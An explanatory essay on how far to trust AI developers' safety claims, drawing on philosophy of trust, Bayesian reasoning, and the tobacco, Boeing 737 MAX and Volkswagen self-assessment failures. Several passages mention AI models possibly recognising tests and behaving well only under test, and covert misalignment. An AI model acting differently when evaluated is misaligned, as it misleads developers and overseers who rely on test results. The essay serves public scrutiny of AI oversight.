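# When to trust AI developers' safety claims and the bodies that oversee them

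## Trust, trustworthiness and warranted distrust

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, choose the safeguards, and then publish safety claims, which are statements about how large the remaining risks are and how well the safeguards work. Most people who hear a safety claim cannot check it, so they have to decide whether to believe the company. They face a similar decision about oversight bodies, meaning the regulators, government institutes and appointed boards that examine or constrain AI developers. Philosophers have long studied decisions of this kind, mostly about trusting individual people, and simple probability theory makes part of their advice exact.

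Developers set out their safety claims and plans mainly in safety frameworks and system cards, both of which they write themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a report published with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. According to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026), OpenAI's framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models into tiers by what they can do, and the tier determines which controls the company must have in place before it develops or deploys a model further. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model named Astra in the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity, the first model to reach it, and initially restricted the most advanced cyber features to vetted users. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling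 Policy v3* that "the central principle is trust" in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

### One claim, and what it would take to check it

In September 2026 Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means, roughly, that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

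Anthropic refers readers to its *Risk Report* (August 2026) for the reasoning. The report divides the argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe and pervasive misalignment the company has not noticed is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's list of the ways things could go wrong is good enough. Anthropic supports the argument partly with its experience of earlier models and the training processes it used. It concedes as a limitation that its models may recognise tests as tests more often than it believes. The public version has redactions, and one section contains Claude's review of the assessment, although Claude is the model family being assessed.

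Neither a lay reader nor a trained scientist with time to spare can check any of this, because the company controls the models, training records and monitoring logs that contain the evidence. Anthropic reports in the system card's summary that outside testing agreed with its own results, but that testing concerned a separate judgement about how far the model can speed up AI research. People who read system cards closely have the same problem. In *Claude Opus 5*, about the slightly earlier model of that name, thezvi complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" (models score so high that the tests no longer separate one from another) and that Anthropic was now "going on vibes". Anyone who accepts the word "low" is therefore mostly relying on Anthropic's own judgement.

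### An attitude and a property

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude that one party takes towards another, and trustworthiness as a property of the other party. A developer is trustworthy in some matter if it is competent, honest and reliable in it, whether or not anyone trusts it.

People can trust something that doesn't deserve it, and distrust something that does. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI systems. Engineers can build a system that deserves trust, but they can't ensure that people will trust it, because people infer trustworthiness from minimal and sometimes irrelevant cues. The same is presumably true of the companies that build these systems. A likeable chief executive, or a sober tone in a long report, may make people trust a company more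 without making its models any safer.

Philosophers disagree about what else trustworthiness requires. Some hold that a trustworthy party must act from goodwill. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, thought self-interest could be enough, since people can trust someone who looks after their interests in order to keep the relationship going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that someone can keep a relationship going while neglecting the other person's interests in ways that person cannot see. The objection carries over well to companies, since a developer that wants to keep its customers has a strong reason to fix the faults they notice but a weaker one to fix faults they would never hear of. Readers can judge a system card without settling the dispute over goodwill, because motives matter there as evidence of how honest and reliable the company is likely to be.

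### Why more trust is the wrong aim

Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher and member of the House of Lords, has argued since at least 2002 that the common complaint about declining public trust is misguided. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she called having more trust "a stupid aim". She reasons that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if the recipient deserves it. Investors, including supposedly shrewd professionals, entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and they would not have been better off trusting him more. People do better when they trust only the trustworthy, so they need to find out who is trustworthy, and in which respects.

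Opinion polls measure attitudes towards whole professions, not whether their members are trustworthy. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Those results are compatible with there being many bad doctors and many careful journalists. Evidence about trustworthiness is much harder to get, for a reason O'Neill considers fundamental: untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, since deception fails when people readily detect it.

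A company cannot "rebuild trust", because other people give it. The company can be trustworthy and supply evidence of this that people can use. Publishing more is not the same as supplying usable evidence. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argued that a flood of unsorted information may add to uncertainty, and that well-placed trust "grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance". She later gave the example of hospital consent forms. The patient's signature protects the doctor from liability, but the patient has often understood very little. A redacted technical risk report has a similar weakness for the general public, though specialists can do more with it. Her example of evidence that does work is the shop where she buys socks, which takes them back without asking questions. She can see that the shop has made itself vulnerable to her by doing this.

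Almost nobody, however, can actively inquire into an AI model. O'Neill sees no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians in any institution, and thinks that every system of checking ends in trusting somebody. She also warns against inferring trust from behaviour. People who tell pollsters that they mistrust the water company still drink tap water, which suggests that they trust it more than they say, but where nobody has a choice, behaviour is poor evidence either way. Giving up a chatbot does not protect a person from public harms, such as someone else using the same model to break into a hospital's computers, so heavy use of a company's products shows little about whether the public believes its safety claims.

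### Distrust needs grounds too

Someone can decline to believe Anthropic's "low" without thinking it is false. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, treats trust and distrust as contraries, which means that nobody can hold both attitudes about the same matter but a person can hold neither. D'Cruz, for example, neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues on financial planning. Hardin called this middle position "wait and see". Distrust goes further because it involves thinking badly of people. It also differs from not relying on them, since someone may choose not to rely on a colleague because she is busy, without suspecting her of anything.

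Katherine Hawley, whose account D'Cruz discusses, ties distrust to commitments. On her view, to distrust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and still not rely on her to meet it. This suits safety frameworks rather well, because they raise expectations that a company can fail to meet. D'Cruz is not sure that the account covers every case. He imagines a recent law graduate who sincerely wants to defend his relative in a difficult trial. The relative doesn't doubt his commitment but declines the offer. D'Cruz thinks that if the graduate had a professional duty to know the limits of his own expertise, distrust is warranted even though nobody has lied. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that sincerely believes its tests are adequate but ought to know that they are not.

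Trudy Govier's list of grounds for distrust, which D'Cruz quotes, includes lying, breaking promises, manipulation, incompetence and lack of concern for the people affected, all of which evidence could establish. An older line of political thought requires less evidence. Hardin wrote that liberalism begins with distrust, since government agents have incentives to arrange benefits for themselves, and that people whose interests they might sacrifice therefore have warrant for distrusting them, even if no official has been caught doing it. Thinkers such as James Madison designed institutions on that assumption. This is a good argument for building checks around AI developers but a weaker one for rejecting any particular safety claim, because an honest company and a dishonest one can face identical incentives. Warranted distrust, then, is distrust supported by evidence about a party's competence,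 honesty or incentives, and some of these kinds of evidence deserve more weight than others.

Losing a reason to trust someone is also different from gaining a reason to distrust them. D'Cruz gives the example of a person with a good record who turns out to have had no feasible option except to be reliable. Her record is no longer a reason to trust her, but it isn't a reason to distrust her either. Much the same is true of a company that kept a promise when it had nothing to gain by breaking it.

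### Two errors and what they cost

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the evidence of trustworthiness. If a calibrated person holds each of a hundred separate claims with 70% confidence, about seventy of them will be true. People can err by trusting the untrustworthy or by distrusting the trustworthy, and O'Neill gives an example of each. Investors who trusted Madoff lost their money, and parents who wrongly mistrusted the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

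Much of the harm from wrongly believing an AI safety claim falls on people who never read it. A government that accepts a false "low" risk rating may put off rules it would otherwise have made, and businesses may connect the model to systems it should not touch. The harm from wrongly disbelieving a claim is easier to overlook. The public may dismiss a true warning as marketing. And if an honest developer gets no more credit than a dishonest one, it has less reason to spend money on being honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that misplaced distrust dishonours people and deprives the distruster of knowledge others could have shared.

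Whether it is worse to accept a false safety claim or reject a true one depends on the stakes, not on how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose acting on a false claim would do nine times as much damage as rejecting a true one. It then makes sense to act on the claim only if it is more than 90% likely to be true. If both errors would do equal damage, the threshold would be 50%. So a regulator can think a developer is probably right and still require more evidence before acting on its claim, without distrusting the developer.

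One bad outcome doesn't show that the person who trusted reasoned badly, since people can have good evidence for trusting someone who turns out not to deserve it. But people should watch for skew in the evidence that reaches them. O'Neill notes that newspapers report untrustworthy conduct and ignore ordinary trustworthy conduct, and that commentators then generalize to all auditors from those of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Coverage of AI companies is probably skewed in the same way, while the companies' own publicity favors good news.

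### How much a statement is worth

A statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. O'Neill's remark about masking shows why this matters so much for safety claims. A company with an unsafe model has much the same reason to call it safe as a company with a safe one, and if both would make the same claim, hearing it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

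Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this. Its odds form is:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 60/40, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

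The figures in this example are invented. Someone is 60% confident that a new model meets its safety standard, and the company then announces that it does. Suppose companies in this position say "safe" 98% of the time when the model meets the standard and 80% of the time when it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.80, or 1.225. The announcement therefore raises the odds that the model meets the standard from 1.5 to about 1.84, and the probability from 60% to about 65%.

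Of 1,000 such models, 600 would meet the standard and 400 would not. The companies would call 588 of the 600 safe, but also 320 of the 400. Of the 908 models called safe, 588 would meet the standard, again about 65%.

Now suppose an auditor who passes 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones examines the model instead. A pass from this auditor is much stronger evidence of soundness than the company's word, even though the auditor is more likely than the company to fail a sound model. A pass from a more lenient auditor, who passes 70% of unsound models, adds almost no evidence.

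| Who vouches for the model | Chance of "safe" or a pass if sound | Chance if unsound | Likelihood ratio | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | about 65% |
| A strict auditor | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | about 87% |
| A lenient auditor | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | about 66% |

The assurances differ in strength almost entirely because of how often each source calls an unsound model "safe". The title "auditor" does not lower that rate by itself, which is why an auditor's independence from the company matters. Even the strict auditor's assurance raises the estimate only to 87%, short of the 90% bar in the earlier example about costs. The company's "safe" still raises the estimate a little, so it is weak evidence of safety, not evidence of danger. If the company had declined to say "safe", which on these figures happens for 2% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones, the estimate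 would have dropped to about 13%.

The 80% could reflect incompetence as well as dishonesty. A company whose tests miss most problems will sincerely call unsound models safe, and this weakens the likelihood ratio just as lying would. Repeating the claim doesn't improve the ratio. A second statement justifies multiplying by another likelihood ratio only if it has grounds of its own, so ten press releases based on one set of tests count roughly as one. O'Neill made a similar point about newspapers, that reading extra copies doesn't make the story more credible.

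In real cases nobody knows the percentages, so people have to estimate them from things like a company's record, its incentives and the chance that outsiders would expose a false claim. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has proposed criteria that help laypeople make such judgements. Rough estimates are still useful because they address the specific question of whether the company would have made the claim even if it were false.

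There is a little evidence for judging Anthropic's "low". Three weeks before the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 changed the company's assessment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. So the wording can get worse, which is better than wording that never changes. But the incidents had already been disclosed, so the change does not show whether Anthropic would do the same over a problem that only it had seen, which is what a reader most needs to know.

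### Trusted to do what?

Philosophers write trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B to do X. O'Neill says sensible people would reply "To do what?" if asked whether they trust primary school teachers. She would trust a teacher she knows to teach the reception class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

One system card can contain many different claims. In its summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic judges that the model has capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones. It reports that, in one set of tests without the safeguards it applies in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated. It rates the risk from misalignment as "low". A reader could consistently accept the unflattering test result, lean towards believing the weapons assessment and suspend judgement on misalignment.

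Trust can also vary across the qualities that make up trustworthiness. One may trust a company's competence but doubt its candour, expecting it to find the worst problems in its models but not necessarily to report them all in the published card. Another developer may tell the public everything it knows but know too little. D'Cruz notes that distrust of competence can stay within one field, as with an electrician nobody would ask to do the plumbing, whereas doubt about someone's goodwill tends to spread to everything they do. If a developer runs one test poorly, readers have reason to doubt that test, but if it conceals a result, they have reason to re-examine its other claims too, including the accurate ones.

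## Lessons from industries that assessed their own safety

When a company conceals a test result, outsiders usually learn of it years later, if at all. People who doubt AI developers therefore tend to argue from older industries. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record in other industries. Some of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote auditing, so they have a stake in this conclusion, and the precedents are worth examining directly.

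Courts and official investigators have documented three failures of industry self-assessment unusually well. Cigarette makers denied for decades that smoking causes disease, Boeing employees helped certify an airliner model that crashed twice within five months, and Volkswagen sold cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. Self-assessment failed in a different way each time, and AI developers resemble some of these companies more than others.

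### Cigarette makers and the "open question"

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a joint response to public worry about smoking, and they hired a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954 the industry ran a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in newspapers across the country. In it the companies called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", said they believed their products were not injurious, and promised to pay for objective research by reputable scientists. For more than forty years they maintained that nobody had proved that cigarettes cause lung cancer.

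The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law. After a nine-month trial, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit upheld most of her judgment in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009). Kessler found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence of harm internally before 1964 while denying it in public. A later Justice Department brief, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, which gives the government's side, quotes her finding that the companies had already documented a large number of known carcinogens in cigarette smoke by the time of the Frank Statement.

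Kessler also found that scientists reached no consensus on the matter until the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health doctor, reported in 1964. So the 1954 call for more research was defensible on its own. The companies deceived smokers by telling them something different from what they acknowledged among themselves, and the difference grew as the companies learned more.

The tobacco companies jointly set up a research council, and company lawyers directed some of its projects with an eye to favourable results. According to the Justice Department, the companies then cited the scientists' conclusions as disinterested work without saying who had paid for it. When secondhand smoke became an issue, executives worried that their own studies might produce unfavourable results, so they created a separate research centre that looked independent. The companies had also agreed in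 1953 that none of them would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than a rival's. This meant customers could no longer learn about the danger from competitors, as they ordinarily might with other products.

Cigarette companies also misled smokers by advertising "light" brands as low in tar and nicotine. The advertised figures could be accurate and still mislead, because smokers of these brands made up for the missing nicotine by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers, and took in more tar as a result. The companies knew this by the late 1960s and early 1970s, and the D.C. Circuit noted evidence that for some time they had understood it better than regulators or public health researchers did.

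Anyone could see some of the warning signs. Scientists had published studies linking smoking to disease before 1953, and the research council was first called the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, so its source of funding was clear from its name. After 1964, a non-expert could trust the Surgeon General over the industry. Showing that the companies knew that what they denied was true took much longer, and required internal documents, former employees and courts that could demand evidence. One company, Liggett, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and it cooperated with the government. Others made evidence harder to get. According to the Justice Department, the court in 2004 partly granted a request for sanctions against Philip Morris for destroying evidence, and faulted eleven of its executives and officers.

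The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Philip Morris and its parent company said in 2006 that Kessler's ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence". But on appeal, the companies' lawyer told the judges that the companies were not challenging any of her findings of fact. Kessler had ordered the companies to publish corrections, which ran in 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

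### Boeing's delegated certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certifies that new aircraft are safe to fly, but it delegates much of the checking. At Boeing, it let some employees check on its behalf whether designs met its requirements. Boeing paid these employees, called authorised representatives, but they were supposed to represent the FAA.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and their position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an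 Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how little outsiders knew about MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who acted on the FAA's behalf, agreed to the plan. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign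 until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will react within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of this evidence, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the combination that later brought both aircraft down. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on.

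This worked differently from the tobacco companies' campaign. Boeing had people whose job was to represent the FAA, and some of them noticed the right problems, but their questions did not reach the agency. An internal survey in 2016 suggests one reason. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to mark the programme's deadlines. The committee's staff also concede that not every failure to tell the FAA broke its rules. Boeing was not required to share the ten-second result, for example, so an aircraft could comply with the regulations even when the FAA lacked facts it badly needed.

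The appeals judges in the tobacco case doubted that a company can intend fraud merely because different employees each know part of the truth. Whether a company intended to deceive matters a great deal for assigning guilt, but much less to someone deciding whether to board a plane, because an assurance given in ignorance can be as unreliable as a dishonest one.

People in the industry knew that the FAA delegated safety work to Boeing and that Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus, but outsiders could not see the flaw in the MCAS software. The Transportation Department's inspector general had published criticism of the FAA's oversight of delegated work in 2011 and 2015. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's factory, wrote to the 737's general manager that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing airplane, but his email was private and was about production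 quality, not MCAS. Most pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash. The FAA did not ground the aircraft until after the second, when China, the European Union, Canada and others had already done so. The committee then obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and heard from whistleblowers.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is sometimes stronger than its evidence supports. Investigators also questioned the airlines' maintenance and, in Lion Air's case, the photographs a mechanic supplied as proof of a repair. But the report's central facts come from Boeing's own emails and memos, and in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two of fraud in 2022, which shows how hard it can be to hold an individual responsible for a company's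 misleading statement.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

US regulators set the limits and the test procedure for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whereas the cigarette makers had chosen their own tests and judged the results themselves. Volkswagen had to show that its cars passed, and it sold them to Americans as "clean diesel".

In a formal notice in September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act by installing software that recognized emissions tests. Laboratory tests follow a standard pattern on rollers, so the software could detect a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It then ran the emissions controls fully, and the cars passed. On the road it ran the controls at reduced strength, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which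 irritate the lungs. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen soon said that some 11 million worldwide had the software.

According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not design an engine that would both meet the new American emissions limits and attract enough customers, so they had engineers write software to detect the test. Some engineers objected that year, but a manager decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

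The public's one real clue was that diesel cars of many makes polluted more on European roads than in laboratories. The European Commission's research centre had published measurements showing this in 2011. But the gap could have had an innocent explanation, because hills, cold weather and hard acceleration all raise emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, then paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment on board. In their 2014 report, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, although both met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

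Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that barely helped. Regulators kept testing and would not approve the next year's diesels without an explanation. In August 2015 an employee told California officials about the cheating, against his superiors' instructions, and the company formally admitted it in September. The researchers succeeded without needing to suspect the cheating or know how it worked, because they could obtain the cars and test them in conditions that Volkswagen had not prepared for.

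### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation also has one of the best-known schemes in which people report their own failings honestly. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines' pilots.

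The FAA invited confidential reports in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 it arranged for NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts there remove the names, issue alerts about urgent hazards and put the anonymous accounts in a public database. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it waives the penalty for a person who filed a report within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person has a clean record for the previous five years.

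NASA has received well over a million reports. It is hard to say how many accidents they have prevented, because flying became safer for many reasons at once, and NASA itself warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs. But the system clearly got people to speak up, because a pilot who admits an error gains protection and loses almost nothing. She reports to a body that can't punish her and has no commercial interests. She also has a personal stake in safety, since she may be on the next flight. Boeing's authorised representatives worked under nearly opposite conditions, since they had reason to fear for their careers if they spoke up and wouldn't be flying the plane themselves.

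An ASRS report describes a particular event that went wrong, and nobody has to take the reporter's word that the aviation system is safe. A company that certifies its own product judges whether the product is safe, and it profits from a favourable judgement. System cards contain both kinds of information. An incident described in enough detail for others to learn from it is closer to a pilot's report, while a rating of "low" risk is closer to self-certification. AI developers that disclose incidents, however, usually get nothing like the protection the FAA gives people who file ASRS reports.

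Even good reporting depends on what the reporter understands. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft with a different crew. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and on his advice the crew cut the electrical power to the control that MCAS was moving. The captain noted several warnings in the maintenance log but not how the crew had regained control, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them. A confidential reporting scheme would not have got that information to them overnight, and no pilot could have identified MCAS as the cause while its maker kept it out of the manual.

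### The argument from precedent

The inference from these cases to AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies that judged their own safety under commercial pressure have misled the public.
2. AI developers judge their own safety under such pressure.
3. So the public should distrust their unverified safety claims.

The first premise is true as worded, but it covers only some companies. Three notorious scandals can't show how common such conduct is, because they were picked for involving companies that misled people. Companies that competently test their own ladders and kettles don't become case studies. Carmakers themselves start most of the hundreds of vehicle recalls in the United States each year, under a law that makes them report safety defects promptly. An argument built on Volkswagen leaves out these companies, which disclose faults in their own products at some cost. It also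 leaves out deceptions that nobody has discovered. Volkswagen's lasted for seven model years in the United States and might have lasted longer if a research group had not paid for a road test. The base rate is unknown because nobody knows how many cases of either kind are missing.

The lack of a base rate weakens the argument less than one might expect. The hypothetical reader from earlier starts out 60% confident in a model whose maker calls 98% of its sound models safe. For the company's statement alone to raise her confidence to 90%, the likelihood ratio would have to be 6. The company could then call an unsound model safe only about 16% of the time, which means it would have to detect and admit about five of every six failures. If it managed half, which is much better than any of the three companies did, its assurance would raise her confidence only to about 75%. The precedents do not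 prove that AI developers fall short of five in six, but they show that large companies with capable engineers can fall far short for years, so a reader needs some positive reason to assume that this company does not.

### How like the three companies AI developers are

The second premise holds up fairly well. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and publicly available products, which seldom reveal whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. AI developers also have more freedom than Boeing or Volkswagen had in one respect, because they choose the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Boeing and Volkswagen had to satisfy, or deceive, a regulator with a fixed standard and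 the power to keep a product off the market. However, Brundage and colleagues also write that many AI developers invest substantially in safety. Similar incentives do not guarantee similar conduct, as Liggett showed when it eventually behaved differently from Philip Morris despite facing much the same market.

AI developers differ most clearly from tobacco companies in publicising some of the dangers of their own products, as OpenAI did with Astra's "Critical" rating and Anthropic with its move from "very low" to "low". No cigarette company did this in the decades of the "open question", apart from Liggett's late confession, and the industry's agreement of 1953 forbade even a hint that one brand was safer than another. The tobacco industry's blanket denial is therefore a poor parallel for AI developers, but its history is still a warning about sincere-sounding commitments, because the Frank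 Statement also put health first and promised independent research. Boeing is probably the closer parallel. It told the FAA a great deal about the 737 MAX but left out the part that would have meant delay and expense. A developer can likewise be frank about one danger and say little about another, and an outsider who sees only the frankness can't tell.

The risks of AI are much less settled than those of smoking were by 1964, when a company that denied the harm was contradicting a scientific consensus. No such consensus exists on the probability that an AI model will evade its developer's control, so a developer that gets it wrong may be honestly mistaken, which is a good reason not to call it a liar. But unsettled science also makes a confident "low" harder to justify, so it is no reason to rely more on the developer's estimate. Cigarette makers, too, spent years using scientific uncertainty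 as an excuse to deny harm.

It also makes mistakes harder to expose. Doctors could count lung cancers without the companies' help, two crashes were impossible to hide, and the West Virginia engineers needed only cars and measuring equipment. Some AI failures will be just as visible. But there are no cases to count for a rare catastrophe that has never happened, and the best evidence about its likelihood may be in the developer's private records. If fear of exposure helps keep companies honest, it does less to keep developers honest about these risks.

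Volkswagen's engineers knowingly deceived regulators with software that made cars behave differently during tests. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody programmed them to. If a model behaved well only under test, its developer could be misled first and then report a false result in good faith. A company's honesty is little protection against this risk, so evidence of honesty should reassure people less about an AI model than about a car.

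### How much of the conclusion survives

The precedents give people good reason, by default, not to accept a developer's unverified reassurance when a mistake could do serious harm, even if they don't think the developer is dishonest. This goes a little further than Hardin's "wait and see", because they have reason to discount the reassurance before they know anything about the company making it. But the precedents don't show that any particular developer conceals results or runs careless tests. That would take evidence about the developer itself, such as a record of broken promises or a result that it reported differently inside and outside the company.

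The default should not become a habit of believing the opposite of whatever a company says. Even a weak assurance is slight evidence of safety, as in the earlier example, and nothing in the three cases makes it evidence of danger. Kessler ruled against the cigarette makers on most points, but she found that the government had not proved its allegation that they deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. Someone who assumed after the Volkswagen scandal that every diesel car cheated would have been wrong about how the BMW performed in the same road tests.

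The cases also don't show that people should simply trust a company's overseer instead. The House committee blamed the FAA as well as Boeing, and reported that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts in Boeing's favour. All three companies went wrong by understating harm, so their histories are a reason for caution about a developer's reassurances, but not a reason to dismiss its reports of danger in its own model.

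## Conflicts of interest and statements made against interest

A company can expect to sell more of a product if it understates the dangers, at least until somebody finds out, and it usually loses something by admitting them. Readers can therefore trust a developer's bad news more than its reassurances, provided they can tell which statements actually go against its interests.

### What a conflict of interest is

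Medical journals began to take conflicts of interest seriously in the 1980s, and drug companies' payments to doctors and researchers were among the main worries. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. His definition has been influential in medicine.

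The term "conflict of interest" describes a person's situation and does not accuse them of misconduct. A judge hearing her brother's lawsuit has a conflict of interest even if she would have ruled against him. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, adds that most secondary interests are legitimate within limits, and that they include ambition and loyalty to friends as well as money. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts people more. Secondary interests can also influence people without their noticing.

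People told that they have a conflict of interest often reply that others should judge them by their decisions. The National Academies answer that the people affected usually can't judge those decisions, and that those who can may not be able to until the damage has occurred. This answer applies well to a "low" risk rating in a system card.

Lawyers may find Thompson's definition too loose. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, argues that the term had long had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy. In law, someone normally has a conflict of interest only if they have a duty to act for somebody else, as a solicitor acts for a client. An AI company has no such general duty to the public, and people don't expect a manufacturer to be neutral about what it sells. But AI developers also judge whether their products are safe enough to release, and other people rely on that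 judgement.

### Bias without lying

A company can mislead people with results that are all true. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), sponsors of drug trials can influence the outcome through the questions they ask, the study's design, conduct and analysis, selective reporting of results, and "spin" in the conclusions.

A company can make its product look better through the choice of comparison alone. In 2006 the psychiatrist Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. In 90% of the trials sponsored by drug companies, the reported overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which maker paid. A sponsor can get such a result without falsifying data, for example by testing its rival's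 drug at an unsuitable dose or by measuring the side effects on which its own drug does well.

Leaving results unpublished can also mislead readers. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the results of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, with what appeared in journals. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36, three were published as negative results, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were never published. A doctor who carefully read every published paper would have thought that nearly all the trials had succeeded.

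AI developers have the same options, none of which requires a false statement. A developer can test for dangers its model is unlikely to show, compare a new model only with its own previous model, or leave an embarrassing test result out of the system card.

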